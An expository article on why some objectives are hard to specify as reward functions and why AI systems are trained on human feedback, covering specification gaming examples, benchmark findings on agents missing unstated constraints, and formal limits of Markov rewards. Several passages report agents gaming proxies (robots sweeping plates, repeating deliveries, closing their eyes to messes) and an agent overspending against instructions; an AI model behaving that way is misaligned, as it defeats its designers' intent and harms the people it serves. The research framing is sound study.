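# Hard-to-specify objectives and why AI systems are trained on human feedback

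## What does it mean for an objective to be hard to specify?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates what it did, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. Deciding how to rate behaviour is easy in chess, because the rules determine who has won. It is much harder for tidying a room or summarising an article, because people know fairly well what they want but cannot turn it into a formula that a computer could use to score the result. Researchers call such objectives hard to specify. They usually cite this difficulty as the reason for training AI systems on human feedback, meaning what people show or tell a system about what they want, instead of a formula written beforehand.

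### Rewards and returns

The system that learns and acts is the agent, and everything it acts upon is its environment. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory tutorial, describes a loop between the two. The agent observes its situation and takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. A reward function is the formula or program that gives a number to each step of behaviour. A trajectory is one complete record of the situations an agent met and the actions it took, such as a whole game of chess. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the return:

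R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here τ is the trajectory, r₁ the reward at its first step and rₙ the reward at its last. Many systems also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return, since chance affects the outcome in most environments.

Only that sum counts, so training has no reason to favour either of two trajectories with equal returns, however different they look to a person. Simple rewards can still work well. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook, Sutton and Barto describe a walking robot that earns reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a robot in a maze that loses a point for every step it spends there. But they add that the designer must choose rewards so that an agent that maximises them also achieves what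 the designer wants.

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a contest in which people judge how well AI agents carry out tasks in Minecraft. They trace the trouble with reward functions to training, which treats the function as the "single source of truth" about good behaviour in any circumstance that could arise. Whoever writes the function therefore has to get the score right even for situations they never thought of. A sensible human assistant given the same formula would treat it as evidence of what the boss wants and allow for gaps in it.

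### Clearing a table

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses a robot that cleans a table as one of its examples to introduce the problem. The paper argues that nobody quite knows how to construct a suitable reward, which has to be a function of the robot's sensors. We can try to construct one for a slightly simpler job, in which the robot has to clear a dining table after a meal. There are eight things on the table.

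An obvious first attempt gives a reward of +1 for each object that leaves the tabletop and subtracts 0.01 for each second, to encourage the robot to work quickly. Carrying the eight objects to the kitchen one at a time takes four minutes, for a return of 8 − 2.40 = 5.60. Sweeping them all onto the floor with one arm takes two seconds, for a return of 7.98, so training that works properly will settle on sweeping.

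The designer then changes the rule so that an object earns its point only when it reaches the kitchen counter, and each breakage loses 5 points. This stops the sweeping, but the robot can now carry a plate back to the table and deliver it again. Each round trip earns 1.00 point and loses 0.30 for the thirty seconds it takes, so the best policy is to keep repeating the trip and never finish. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same flaw in a fictional office-cleaning robot, which earns reward for cleaning up messes and so makes new ones.

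Another patch rewards only the final state, giving +1 for each object on the counter when the robot stops. This ends the laps, but the robot still ignores everything the designer forgot to mention. It takes the plate of a guest who is still eating, puts somebody's phone among the dirty glasses, and scrapes the wall because the short way round the corner is narrow. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection of small test environments, gives a similar list of unstated conditions for a robot whose only task is to move a box: it should not break a vase on the way, scratch the furniture or bump into people. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that there are many kinds of "vase", including short-circuiting a socket, and that penalising every possible disruption may not be feasible. The robot loses no reward for wrecking something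 the function omits, so it will do so for even a tiny gain on the task.

Suppose the designer does remember the wall and the forks. Scuffs and dropped forks then need penalties on the same scale as plates and seconds. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) noted in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork" is difficult in practice. If the penalty for a scuff is 0.1, the robot will scrape the wall whenever that saves more than ten seconds. If the penalty is 5, the robot will leave a single plate on the table whenever the chance of a scuff on the way is above 14 per cent, because the trip is worth only 0.70 after the time penalty. Dropping a clean fork is an even odder case, since it does no damage, and few people could say how many seconds of delay it is worth.

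Littman and colleagues think reward functions work best when every outcome has a natural common unit, such as time, money or energy. They also observe that the reward values often need changing when the environment changes. A scuff penalty that works in a flat with wide doorways may be quite wrong in the flat next door, and the designer then has to try new values and train again.

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives a similar example of a self-driving car whose designer penalises crashes and rewards arrival. The car drives on the shoulder because nobody has ruled it out. Designers may simply forget to rule something out, but Sorg argues that they also often do not fully understand their own preferences until they see an agent violate them.

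Trained systems show the same pattern. In one experiment in *RDA* (2026), a simulated humanoid was supposed to stand behind a package, keep in contact with it and push it gently to a target. People wrote some of the reward functions, and others came from Eureka, an automated method that uses a language model to write reward code. With both kinds, the humanoid learned to kick or throw the package.

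The number of objects on the counter is a proxy, meaning something measurable that the designer rewards in place of what they want. Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when an agent scores highly on the written objective without doing what the designer meant. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that for many tasks people can easily supply a proxy that reflects what they have in mind, and that the harder part is making it robust to the ways an agent might exploit it.

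### Inexpressible, unwritable, unmeasurable

"Hard to specify" can mean at least three things, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

An objective may be inexpressible, meaning that no reward function of the usual form captures it. The usual form scores each step from the current situation and action alone, regardless of what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no such function. This limit is mathematical, so even a designer with unlimited patience would face it.

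An objective may instead be unwritable, meaning that a suitable function exists but nobody can produce it. Table-clearing looks like an example. Presumably some enormous function would score every possible evening as the householder would, but writing it would mean anticipating every guest, object and wall. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, a dataset that grew out of the BASALT contest, similarly say that the designer has to enumerate all potential outcomes or constraints in advance. This difficulty depends on what people can do, so it comes in degrees and could be reduced by better tools, which researchers are still building. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), for example, guides its user in stages from a task description to a reward function, and sets the relative weights by asking which outcomes the user prefers. For now, even specialists have trouble,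 and Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found them writing faulty rewards for a very simple simulated world.

An objective may also be clear but hard to measure. "Take the plate when the guest has finished" is a precise rule, but a camera cannot always show whether the guest has finished. Amodei and colleagues call such objectives partially observed goals. Their office robot is supposed to make the office clean, but its reward can depend only on the messes it sees, and it can reduce the number it sees to zero by closing its eyes. In other cases, the facts can be obtained but take too long to check. The owner of the office could spend hours inspecting the result, but nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on a quicker check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

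These categories overlap somewhat. Amodei and colleagues note that, in principle, some function of the robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it tends to involve such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it. In theory, then, an unmeasurable objective is also an unwritable one. The distinction is still useful in practice because the remedies differ. An unwritable objective calls for a richer formal language, while an unmeasurable one calls for better sensors or for somebody who can see more than the robot does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for this last remedy in its mathematics, since the designer may observe things that the agent does not and sends the agent a learning signal that reflects the designer's own preferences.

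### Two jobs for one number

The purpose of a reward can also cause confusion. Sorg explains that, in standard practice, the same reward function defines the task by evaluating the agent and guides the agent towards success as it learns. Abel and colleagues call rewards in the guiding role "bread crumbs".

It is hard for one reward to do both jobs when success is rare. A reward that directly measures success at table-clearing might be 1 if the householder is satisfied at the end and 0 otherwise. A robot that starts out with random arm movements could go weeks without earning a point, and so learn nothing. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the common response, in which a teacher replaces the sparse original reward with a more informative one. Here the designer might add a tenth of a point for lifting a plate. This speeds up learning, but it also lets the robot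 earn a high score by lifting and lowering the same plate all evening without clearing the table.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want done and leave the method to the agent. They argue that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for captures, it may learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. Booth and colleagues say that practitioners seldom follow this advice. They note that Sutton and Barto themselves depart from it elsewhere in their textbook, where they give an agent a bonus to encourage exploration.

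An example of reward hacking supports the claim that objectives are hard to specify only if the fault lies in the function that was supposed to define the task. Sorg proposes keeping that function, which holds the designer's preferences, separate from the one used to train the agent. Anyone can specify the objective of chess in one line, so a chess program that hoards captured pieces shows only that its designer added a bad hint.

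### The argument for human feedback

Shah and colleagues use "learning from human feedback" broadly. They count any information about the designer's intent as feedback, whether or not it corrects something the agent did. This includes demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, and comparisons, in which a person judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better. For example, a householder could clear the table once while the robot records it, or watch two videos of the robot at work and pick the better one. Even a hand-written reward function counts as feedback. Elsewhere the phrase often has a narrower meaning. For language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as learning a reward from people's comparisons of outputs and then using that reward to train the model.

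The argument for using feedback in the broad sense runs as follows.

1. Training pushes an agent towards whatever its reward function scores highly, in every situation the agent meets.
2. For many tasks that people care about, nobody can write a function that gives the right scores in all those situations. What people can write is a proxy.
3. An agent that trains hard enough on a proxy tends to find behaviour that scores well and that its designer does not want.
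4. People can often recognise good behaviour in these tasks although they cannot define it, and sometimes they can demonstrate it.
5. Their judgements and demonstrations therefore carry information about the objective that the written function lacks.
6. So training for these tasks should draw on that information.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Christiano and colleagues built their method around this step, to handle tasks in which people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily produce it. However, a judge who watches a video of the cleared table cannot see a hairline crack in a glass any better than the robot's camera can, so an objective that is unmeasurable for the robot may also be unmeasurable for the judge. Inexpressible objectives raise a different problem, because a reward function of the usual form has the same limits whether a method learns it from people's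 judgements or somebody writes it by hand. The argument is most convincing for unwritable objectives, where the right scores exist and a person can supply them case by case.

Step 6 is also weaker than many of its users assume, because developers can use human judgement without discarding the written function. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses people's preferences to correct a proxy that a person wrote. On benchmarks chosen for being prone to reward hacking, it did substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone.

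## Which tasks are given as examples, and what makes each one hard to write down?

Arguments for human feedback often use the same few examples: a robot doing a backflip, a good summary, an assistant that knows when to object, a recommender system that improves its users' lives, and a law that requires AI to be fair. Each objective is hard to write down for a different reason. The table groups these examples and a few related cases by the main cause of the difficulty. The last column shows whether the objective would still be hard to write if the agent perceived everything about its situation and understood it as well as a person would.

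| Example | Main cause | Where a written objective breaks | Still hard with perfect perception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip, folded shirt | The concept is hard to detect | The program receives joint angles or pixels, and somebody has to define a flip or a fold in those terms | Mostly not |
| Summary, scrambled egg | Quality is a matter of taste | The right answer varies with the reader or the diner | Yes, until the agent knows whom it is serving |
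| Diamond necklace | Unlisted exceptions | Nobody can list every case in which the assistant should stop and ask | Partly |
| Clearing a table, deleting old files | Unstated side constraints | The instruction leaves out what the agent must not damage | Partly |
| Recommender for wellbeing, medical advice | The outcome is unobservable | The effect comes later, and usually nobody records it | Yes |
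| "Fair" or "safe" AI | People disagree about the goal | There is no agreed definition to write down | Yes |

Most of these objectives can't be written down, and wellbeing can't be measured either. Disagreement about the objective is a separate problem, because the argument for human feedback depends on there being a single objective to find.

### Backflips and folded shirts

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by asking people which of two short clips looked better. They chose the backflip because it was unclear how to write a reward for it by hand. It is hard to specify even though the simulator supplies exact heights, angles and speeds, because a backflip is a pattern in those numbers over a second or so, and people recognise the pattern without knowing the numbers.

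However, the announcement of the same work, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), has a footnote with a reward function that the researchers wrote themselves in two hours. In words, it is:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

The formula includes neither a full turn nor a landing. Presumably it works because a robot that falls over stops spinning and so stops getting reward. The robot did learn to flip, but OpenAI thought the result much less elegant than the flip trained on feedback, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The example therefore shows that feedback was quicker and produced a nicer flip, but it is weak evidence that some objectives cannot be written down at all.

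Since then, AI models have come to do much of the work of turning a word into a reward. In *Text2Reward* (2023), a language model writes the reward code. Its sample code for the same robot's back flip rewards fast rotation and subtracts 100 points when anything but the foot touches the ground. But the code uses the absolute value of the rotation speed, so spinning forwards earns as much as spinning backwards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the formula with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and trains a simulated humanoid to kneel or do the splits from a one-sentence description.

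Judging real robots on video has proved harder. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at *unfolding* the shirt. GPT-5.3 wrote code that rewarded any change between one frame and the next, without flagging the mismatch. Their remedy uses one model call to describe the video without being told the task, and another to work out what success would look like and score the description against that.

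This method does better with more capable models. In January 2026, *RoboReward* (2026) reported large and uneven gaps in how well leading models judged robots, and a small model trained specially for the job beat all of them on the paper's benchmark. By November, Memmel and colleagues had beaten that specialised model on the same benchmark using GPT-6 Astra with no robot-specific training. When success is visible in a picture and people agree on what it looks like, the objective is no longer very hard to specify. In the backflip example, elegance is still hard to specify because it is a matter of taste.

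### Summaries and scrambled eggs

Shah and colleagues argue that a summary's quality depends on which details of the article matter most, and that this varies too much with context for anyone to formalise. If a newspaper reports that a factory will close in March, an employee wants the date and the redundancy terms, while an investor wants to know what the closure will cost. A formula could count the facts in a summary, or the words it shares with a human-written one, but neither count changes with the reader.

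To summarize an article, a system has to understand it well enough to see what is central, which was a serious obstacle for the systems of 2021 and is a much smaller one now. It also has to know what the reader needs. Even a perfect understanding of the article does not help with that, but a sentence from the reader, such as "I own shares in the company", often would.

Current assistants do not always use such information when they have it. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants on long pieces of work, found that agents often gave a plausible answer to the stated request but did not address the user's preferences about content or format until the user spelled them out. Some ignored things the user had established in earlier sessions. A better assistant would have found the objective in those cases, because the information was available.

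The scrambled egg, which Christiano and colleagues mention alongside the table-cleaning robot, is a simpler case of taste. A good enough camera can tell a runny egg from a dry one, but which is better depends only on the diner's preference. The diner can show that preference by tasting two eggs and choosing one. Human feedback suits this kind of objective best, since the person giving it is also the authority on the answer. Choosing one recipe for a thousand diners is harder because their preferences may differ.

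### The necklace that Alice cannot afford

Shah and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay rent. A human assistant would probably point this out and ask her to confirm, or might even refuse. They argue that nobody can specify in advance exactly when an assistant should hold back. They suggest training the AI to check with the user whenever a person in its place would do so.

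A rule such as "Do not spend money that the user needs for rent" would cover Alice, unless her salary arrives tomorrow, or she can return the necklace for a full refund, or she is moving out and owes no more rent. These exceptions need their own conditions. Even an assistant that could see Alice's bank balance, lease and calendar would need the same list to know which combinations of facts should stop the purchase.

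Developers have partly avoided the list by using a blanket rule. According to AARP, ChatGPT asks for permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase. The rule can fail, as it did in 2025 when Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking. In a response printed by the NZ Herald, OpenAI promised stricter confirmation and better detection of "ambiguous scenarios", but somebody then has to decide what counts as ambiguous. Asking for permission also may not prevent a mistake. Alice wants the necklace and has forgotten the rent, so she will say yes unless the assistant mentions the rent.

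PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The customer has approved a budget, but may not want the non-refundable fare or the travel insurance that the agent picks within it. If the agent asked about every such choice, it would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

One real case closely resembles the necklace example. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes how Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small start-up, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It secured one for about $30,000, which he could not afford. But a New York Times report reprinted in The Star (2026) says the agent went against his original instructions when it agreed to pay. The founder of the company behind the agent told CBS News that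 such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. So the agent may have mishandled what Heyneman wrote, rather than run into an exception that nobody had thought to write down.

### What the instruction leaves out

An exception is a reason not to carry out an instruction as given. A side constraint limits how the agent may carry it out, as the unmentioned wall and glasses do in the table-clearing example. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) collects everyday examples for phone assistants. An instruction to "delete old documents to free up space" does not cover active projects or files without a backup. Someone who asks an assistant to forward an email thread to a new supplier expects it to remove the internal remarks about pricing first.

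Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured in *AM-Bench* what happens when instructions omit such constraints. They wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then made versions that left out or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints. Five models attempted every version. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. When the instructions omitted the constraints, the agents finished about as often (77.5%) but complied in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both.

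Part of that collapse comes from the design, since the scoring still enforced prohibitions that the agents could no longer read, some of which would have been hard to guess. But the agents obeyed nearly every constraint that somebody had stated, so the difficulty was in stating them. Huang and colleagues estimated that even if users had fully answered every question the agents asked, compliance would have risen only to 9.4%, because the agents seldom asked when a constraint was missing.

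Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested the more hopeful case, where the agent can discover the constraint by looking around. Their 205 scenarios run on a simulated iPhone, and the best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every hidden requirement in 48.3% of them. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary requests because they kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. At least one leading model also had to pass each scenario, so the hidden requirements were all within reach of early 2026 models. The models often acted without first checking the calendar or the current settings.

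Better models should therefore remove much of this difficulty, and of the necklace problem. A capable model can infer that people want to keep their only copy of a file and that tenants have to pay rent, even if nobody writes it down, but it can't infer that Alice has already arranged to borrow the rent from her sister, or that a particular folder matters to her for reasons she has never mentioned.

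### Wellbeing

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. Most rank items by predicted engagement, such as the chance of a click. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that engagement is only partial evidence that people value what they see, because they sometimes reply to a post because it made them angry, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

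*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how platforms try to do better by naming an outcome they care about, turning it into a metric, and using the metric to adjust the ranking. All three steps are difficult when the outcome is wellbeing. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) calls long-term wellbeing a major open problem because researchers define it differently, platforms struggle to measure it in a running product, and the effects take months or years to appear. Most studies of social media also cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of everything else people do on the site.

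Even the more modest aim of showing people things they will find useful is hard to pursue because, as *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) notes, platforms rarely collect data on how much users benefit. In the paper's mathematical model, a patient platform that mixes riskier items in with popular ones can still come close to the best possible result for users while losing little engagement. But that result concerns how much people get out of the items they choose, which is easier to learn than whether their lives are going better a year later. Even a perfect understanding of every video would not reveal how their lives are going.

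Medical advice, one of the tasks behind recent work on training without checkable answers, has a similar gap. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes, worked well in mathematics and coding but left open-ended tasks without a comparable signal. One evaluation they list is HealthBench (2025), which grades answers about health against written criteria. If a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever, the parent may not follow the advice, and the developer almost never learns how the child fared. The criteria can be used to reward an answer that tells the parent when to see a doctor, but not to reward the child's recovery.

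For recommenders, Shah and colleagues propose training the system to promote content that people predict would improve the user's wellbeing. Nobody observes the actual effect on wellbeing, but people can predict it. The prediction is still a proxy, and its quality depends on how well people forecast. They offer this only as an example and say they would not be surprised if another solution turned up. They also note that people may reasonably disagree about what improves wellbeing, and that human feedback cannot settle the disagreement because it can only match some particular person's predictions.

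### "Fair" and "safe"

Shah and colleagues also give an example from law. They argue that legislators cannot simply require AI to be "beneficial", "fair" or "safe", because nobody knows how to define these terms or build systems that meet them. They suggest that a law could instead require developers to train a system to match the conception of fairness that a "reasonable person" would agree with. Developers would use human feedback to teach the system this conception.

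Better models will not solve this, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what is fair. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and its model predicts perfectly who would repay: 60 people in one group and 40 in the other. If the bank lends to those 100 people, it treats everybody who would repay alike, and one regulator calls that fair. Another regulator thinks fairness means equal approval rates, and objects to 60% against 40%. To approve 50 from each group, the bank would have to turn away ten people who would repay and lend to ten who would not.

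"Safe" is similarly hard to define. Even if a model could predict exactly how many people a product would injure, people would still disagree about how many injuries are acceptable and who should bear the risk.

A reasonable person could side with either regulator, so the proposed standard does not choose between them. If a system were trained on feedback from a group of raters, its definition of fairness would depend on who the raters were and how the developer combined their answers. If legislators leave the definition open, the company chooses it when it hires the raters.

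## Are there tasks that no reward function can express?

Even a goal that people agree on may be impossible to express as a reward function. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the 2018 textbook, took the opposite view in 2004. Under his reward hypothesis, pursuing any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, say that researchers often treat this as an assumption that frames the rest of the field. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, by Skalse and Abate, argues that several natural kinds of task are counterexamples.

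In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) consider what an agent could learn by pursuing a single goal, rather than whether every goal can be expressed as a reward. They think that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, for example, would have to learn to recognise dirty utensils and to persuade young children to make less mess. Their claim is compatible with human feedback, which they suggest can supply the reward for goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. In their kitchen example, a person could judge cleanliness by occasional inspection.

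### What counts as a task

Whether a reward function can express a task depends on how we define a task. Abel and colleagues considered three definitions and stated what a reward function must do to realise a task under each.

- **A set of acceptable policies.** The designer divides all policies into good and bad. A reward function realises the task if the good policies all have the same expected return and every bad policy has a lower one.
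- **An ordering of policies.** The designer ranks some policies above others and may leave some unranked. The expected returns have to follow the same order.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks records of behaviour of a fixed length, for instance to say that the agent should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or else get to a halfway point within twenty. The returns of the trajectories have to follow the same order.

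Abel and colleagues considered only Markov reward functions, the usual kind, which depend on the current step alone. They proved that under each definition of a task, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a suitable reward function always exists if a task is defined more narrowly, as one fixed policy that the agent should end up with. The designer can give one point for that policy's action in each situation and nothing for any other action. Difficulties arise only when the designer also cares how other policies compare. Skalse and Abate think designers should care, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, and the reward therefore has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

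### One walk in the park and one by the river

Abel and colleagues' main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot walks a dog every morning and evening, and can take it to the park (action 1) or along the river (action 2). The owner wants one walk of each kind per day, in either order. The robot knows only whether it is morning or evening.

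This gives four policies. V₁₂ is the expected return from going to the park in the morning and the river in the evening, and the other three follow the same pattern. The choice of route has no effect on whether morning or evening comes next, so every policy meets the same number of mornings, M, and the same number of evenings, E. (If later rewards count for less, M and E are the totals after that reduction.) Let m₁ and m₂ be the rewards for the park and the river in the morning, and e₁ and e₂ the rewards for them in the evening. Then:

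V₁₁ = M·m₁ + E·e₁

V₂₂ = M·m₂ + E·e₂

V₁₂ = M·m₁ + E·e₂

V₂₁ = M·m₂ + E·e₁

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so:

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

The owner needs V₁₂ and V₂₁ to tie for the highest return. If that return is V, then V₁₁ and V₂₂ add up to 2V, and since neither can be more than V, both must equal V. A robot that goes to the park twice a day therefore earns the same return as one that does what the owner wants. Raising the reward for a morning in the park does not help, because the robot that goes again in the evening gets the same increase.

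The same thing happens when actions do affect what comes next. With a Markov reward, an action that is optimal in one state remains optimal whichever optimal actions the agent takes in other states. If going to the park is optimal in both the morning and the evening, then going both times is an optimal policy.

"Always move in the same direction" can't be expressed either, for a similar reason. Suppose an agent can start on any square of a grid and sees only its coordinates. A designer can easily reward it for always going left. But this task requires four policies to be equally good: always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are best policies, then every direction is a best move on every square, and wandering is as good as going straight.

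Some tasks are impossible to express only if all good policies must have the same return. If the owner objects only to two river walks in a day, three policies are acceptable, but by the equation, if those three have equal returns, the fourth must too. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser version, in which good policies may have different returns as long as they all beat the bad ones. Giving one point for each park walk then works, because only the policy with two river walks earns nothing. The original task still can't be expressed, because if V₁₂ and V₂₁ were both higher than V₁₁ and V₂₂, the two sides of the equation could not be equal.

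Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people do not choose tasks at random, so we can't infer much from this about how often reward functions would fail to express a task that somebody wants.

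### Finding a reward function by computer

Abel and colleagues also showed that, for any finite environment, a computer can determine whether a reward function can express a given task. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, as in the four equations above, and the weights depend on how often the policy visits each state. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in which the rewards are the unknowns. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. It runs in polynomial time, so the work grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. This requires that the rewards can take any value. If the designer allows only 0 and 1, the problem can become NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems.

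They tried the method on a standard test environment, a grid of twelve squares in which one square is on fire and the agent sometimes slips sideways. The task consisted of two policies that were extremely cautious near the fire. An ordinary learning algorithm using the computed rewards quickly found one of the two. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour.

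This is less useful to a designer than it sounds, because the computer needs a complete description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. Even the twelve-square grid has 262,144 policies, because the agent must choose among four directions on each of nine squares. A designer who could list the acceptable ones could simply program the agent to follow one of them.

### One reward function for many buildings

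Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that suits them all, which is a problem for a designer who does not know where the agent will work. In their example, the agent moves between two rooms, A and B, and has to take action 1 in room A and action 2 in room B. In one environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch rooms", so an agent that does the task ends up staying in A, and the designer has to make A more rewarding than B. In the other environment, the two actions have the opposite effects, so the agent ends up staying in B, and the designer has to make B more rewarding. No reward that depends only on the room can do both. Rewarding the action itself would solve this example, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for such rewards too.

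Skalse and Abate give a more natural example, the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to where it started. The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must not go anywhere that would make this impossible. A designer who knows the building can find every door that locks behind the robot and penalise going through it. Skalse and Abate proved that instructions like this, about what the agent could do, have a suitable reward function in each environment. They also proved that no single function works in every environment unless the instruction doesn't really depend on how the environment works.

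A reward function that expresses the task perfectly in the designer's test building may therefore express a different task in a customer's home. If there are only a few possible environments and the designer can describe them all, a single linear program can find a reward function that works in every one, if one exists. A company that sells robots to the public can't describe every customer's home in advance, so it would have to give the robot the rule about returning and have it work out in each home which doors to avoid.

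### Adding memory

The dog-walking task becomes easy to express if the robot remembers the morning's route. The evening then splits into two states, "evening after the park" and "evening after the river", and the designer can give a point for taking the other route. In general, a reward may depend on the whole history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that if somebody's preferences are consistent enough to give every history a numerical value, the reward for each step can be how much that step changes the value, so the reward hypothesis holds trivially.

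Whether a reward can express aversion to risk also depends on memory. Many people would prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard formulas for this kind of caution, when applied to the total return, have no equivalent Markov reward. Silver and colleagues say that rewards can represent aversion to risk. Both claims can be true, because in Silver's framework the environment issues the reward, which can depend on everything that has happened.

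However, the number of possible histories grows very quickly. A complete record of one week's walks has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 versions, and a second week multiplies that by 16,384 again. The robot would have to learn what to do in situations it almost never meets twice. Much of the record may be irrelevant, though. If the owner wants equal numbers of park and river walks over the week, the robot needs only a running count of park walks, which has at most 15 values.

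*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a method for finding the smallest memory of the past that still allows planning one step at a time. The method merges two histories if they end in the same situation and the person would value any possible future the same way after either one. But it requires a full account of the person's preferences, which designers usually lack.

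Reward machines, a more practical tool, divide a task into stages, each with its own reward function. An event such as picking up a parcel moves the agent to the next stage. Standard reward machines have no open-ended memory, so they are unsuitable for tasks that involve unlimited counting. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends them to such tasks. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point to 2025 work that can handle goals such as keeping a total within a range.

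In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and formulas in logic. They concluded that none was both able to express most of what the others could and straightforward to train on with current techniques.

### Which preferences a Markov reward can represent

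Michael Bowling and three co-authors looked for the exact boundary in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They define a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and not over policies. Under some assumptions about how these preferences apply to policies, they proved that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

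- **Completeness:** given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** somebody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and his co-authors added a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose that u measures how good a history is, and that the same step t comes before two histories A and B. The condition is:

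u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step t. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference about what happens later, but cannot reverse it. The dog owner's preferences break this condition, because the river is the better choice for the evening after a morning in the park but the worse choice after a morning by the river.

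Some reasonable goals break the other conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* questions completeness, since a person may have no common measure for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Independence can fail when a designer sets a limit, for example by asking for the fastest taxi whose average risk stays below some level. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, which rules out "safety first, and speed only to break ties". But their proof covers policies that choose actions at random, of which there are infinitely many. If the designer has only a finite number of policies to rank, a large enough weight on safety gives the same order.

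### Back to the dining table

These limits explain little of what went wrong with the table-clearing robot. A Markov reward could stop even the endless laps with the same plate by taking away a point whenever a plate leaves the counter. It could also penalise the robot for taking the guest's dinner or scraping the wall. For most everyday tasks, a suitable reward function exists, but it is hard to write, and even specialists often get it wrong.

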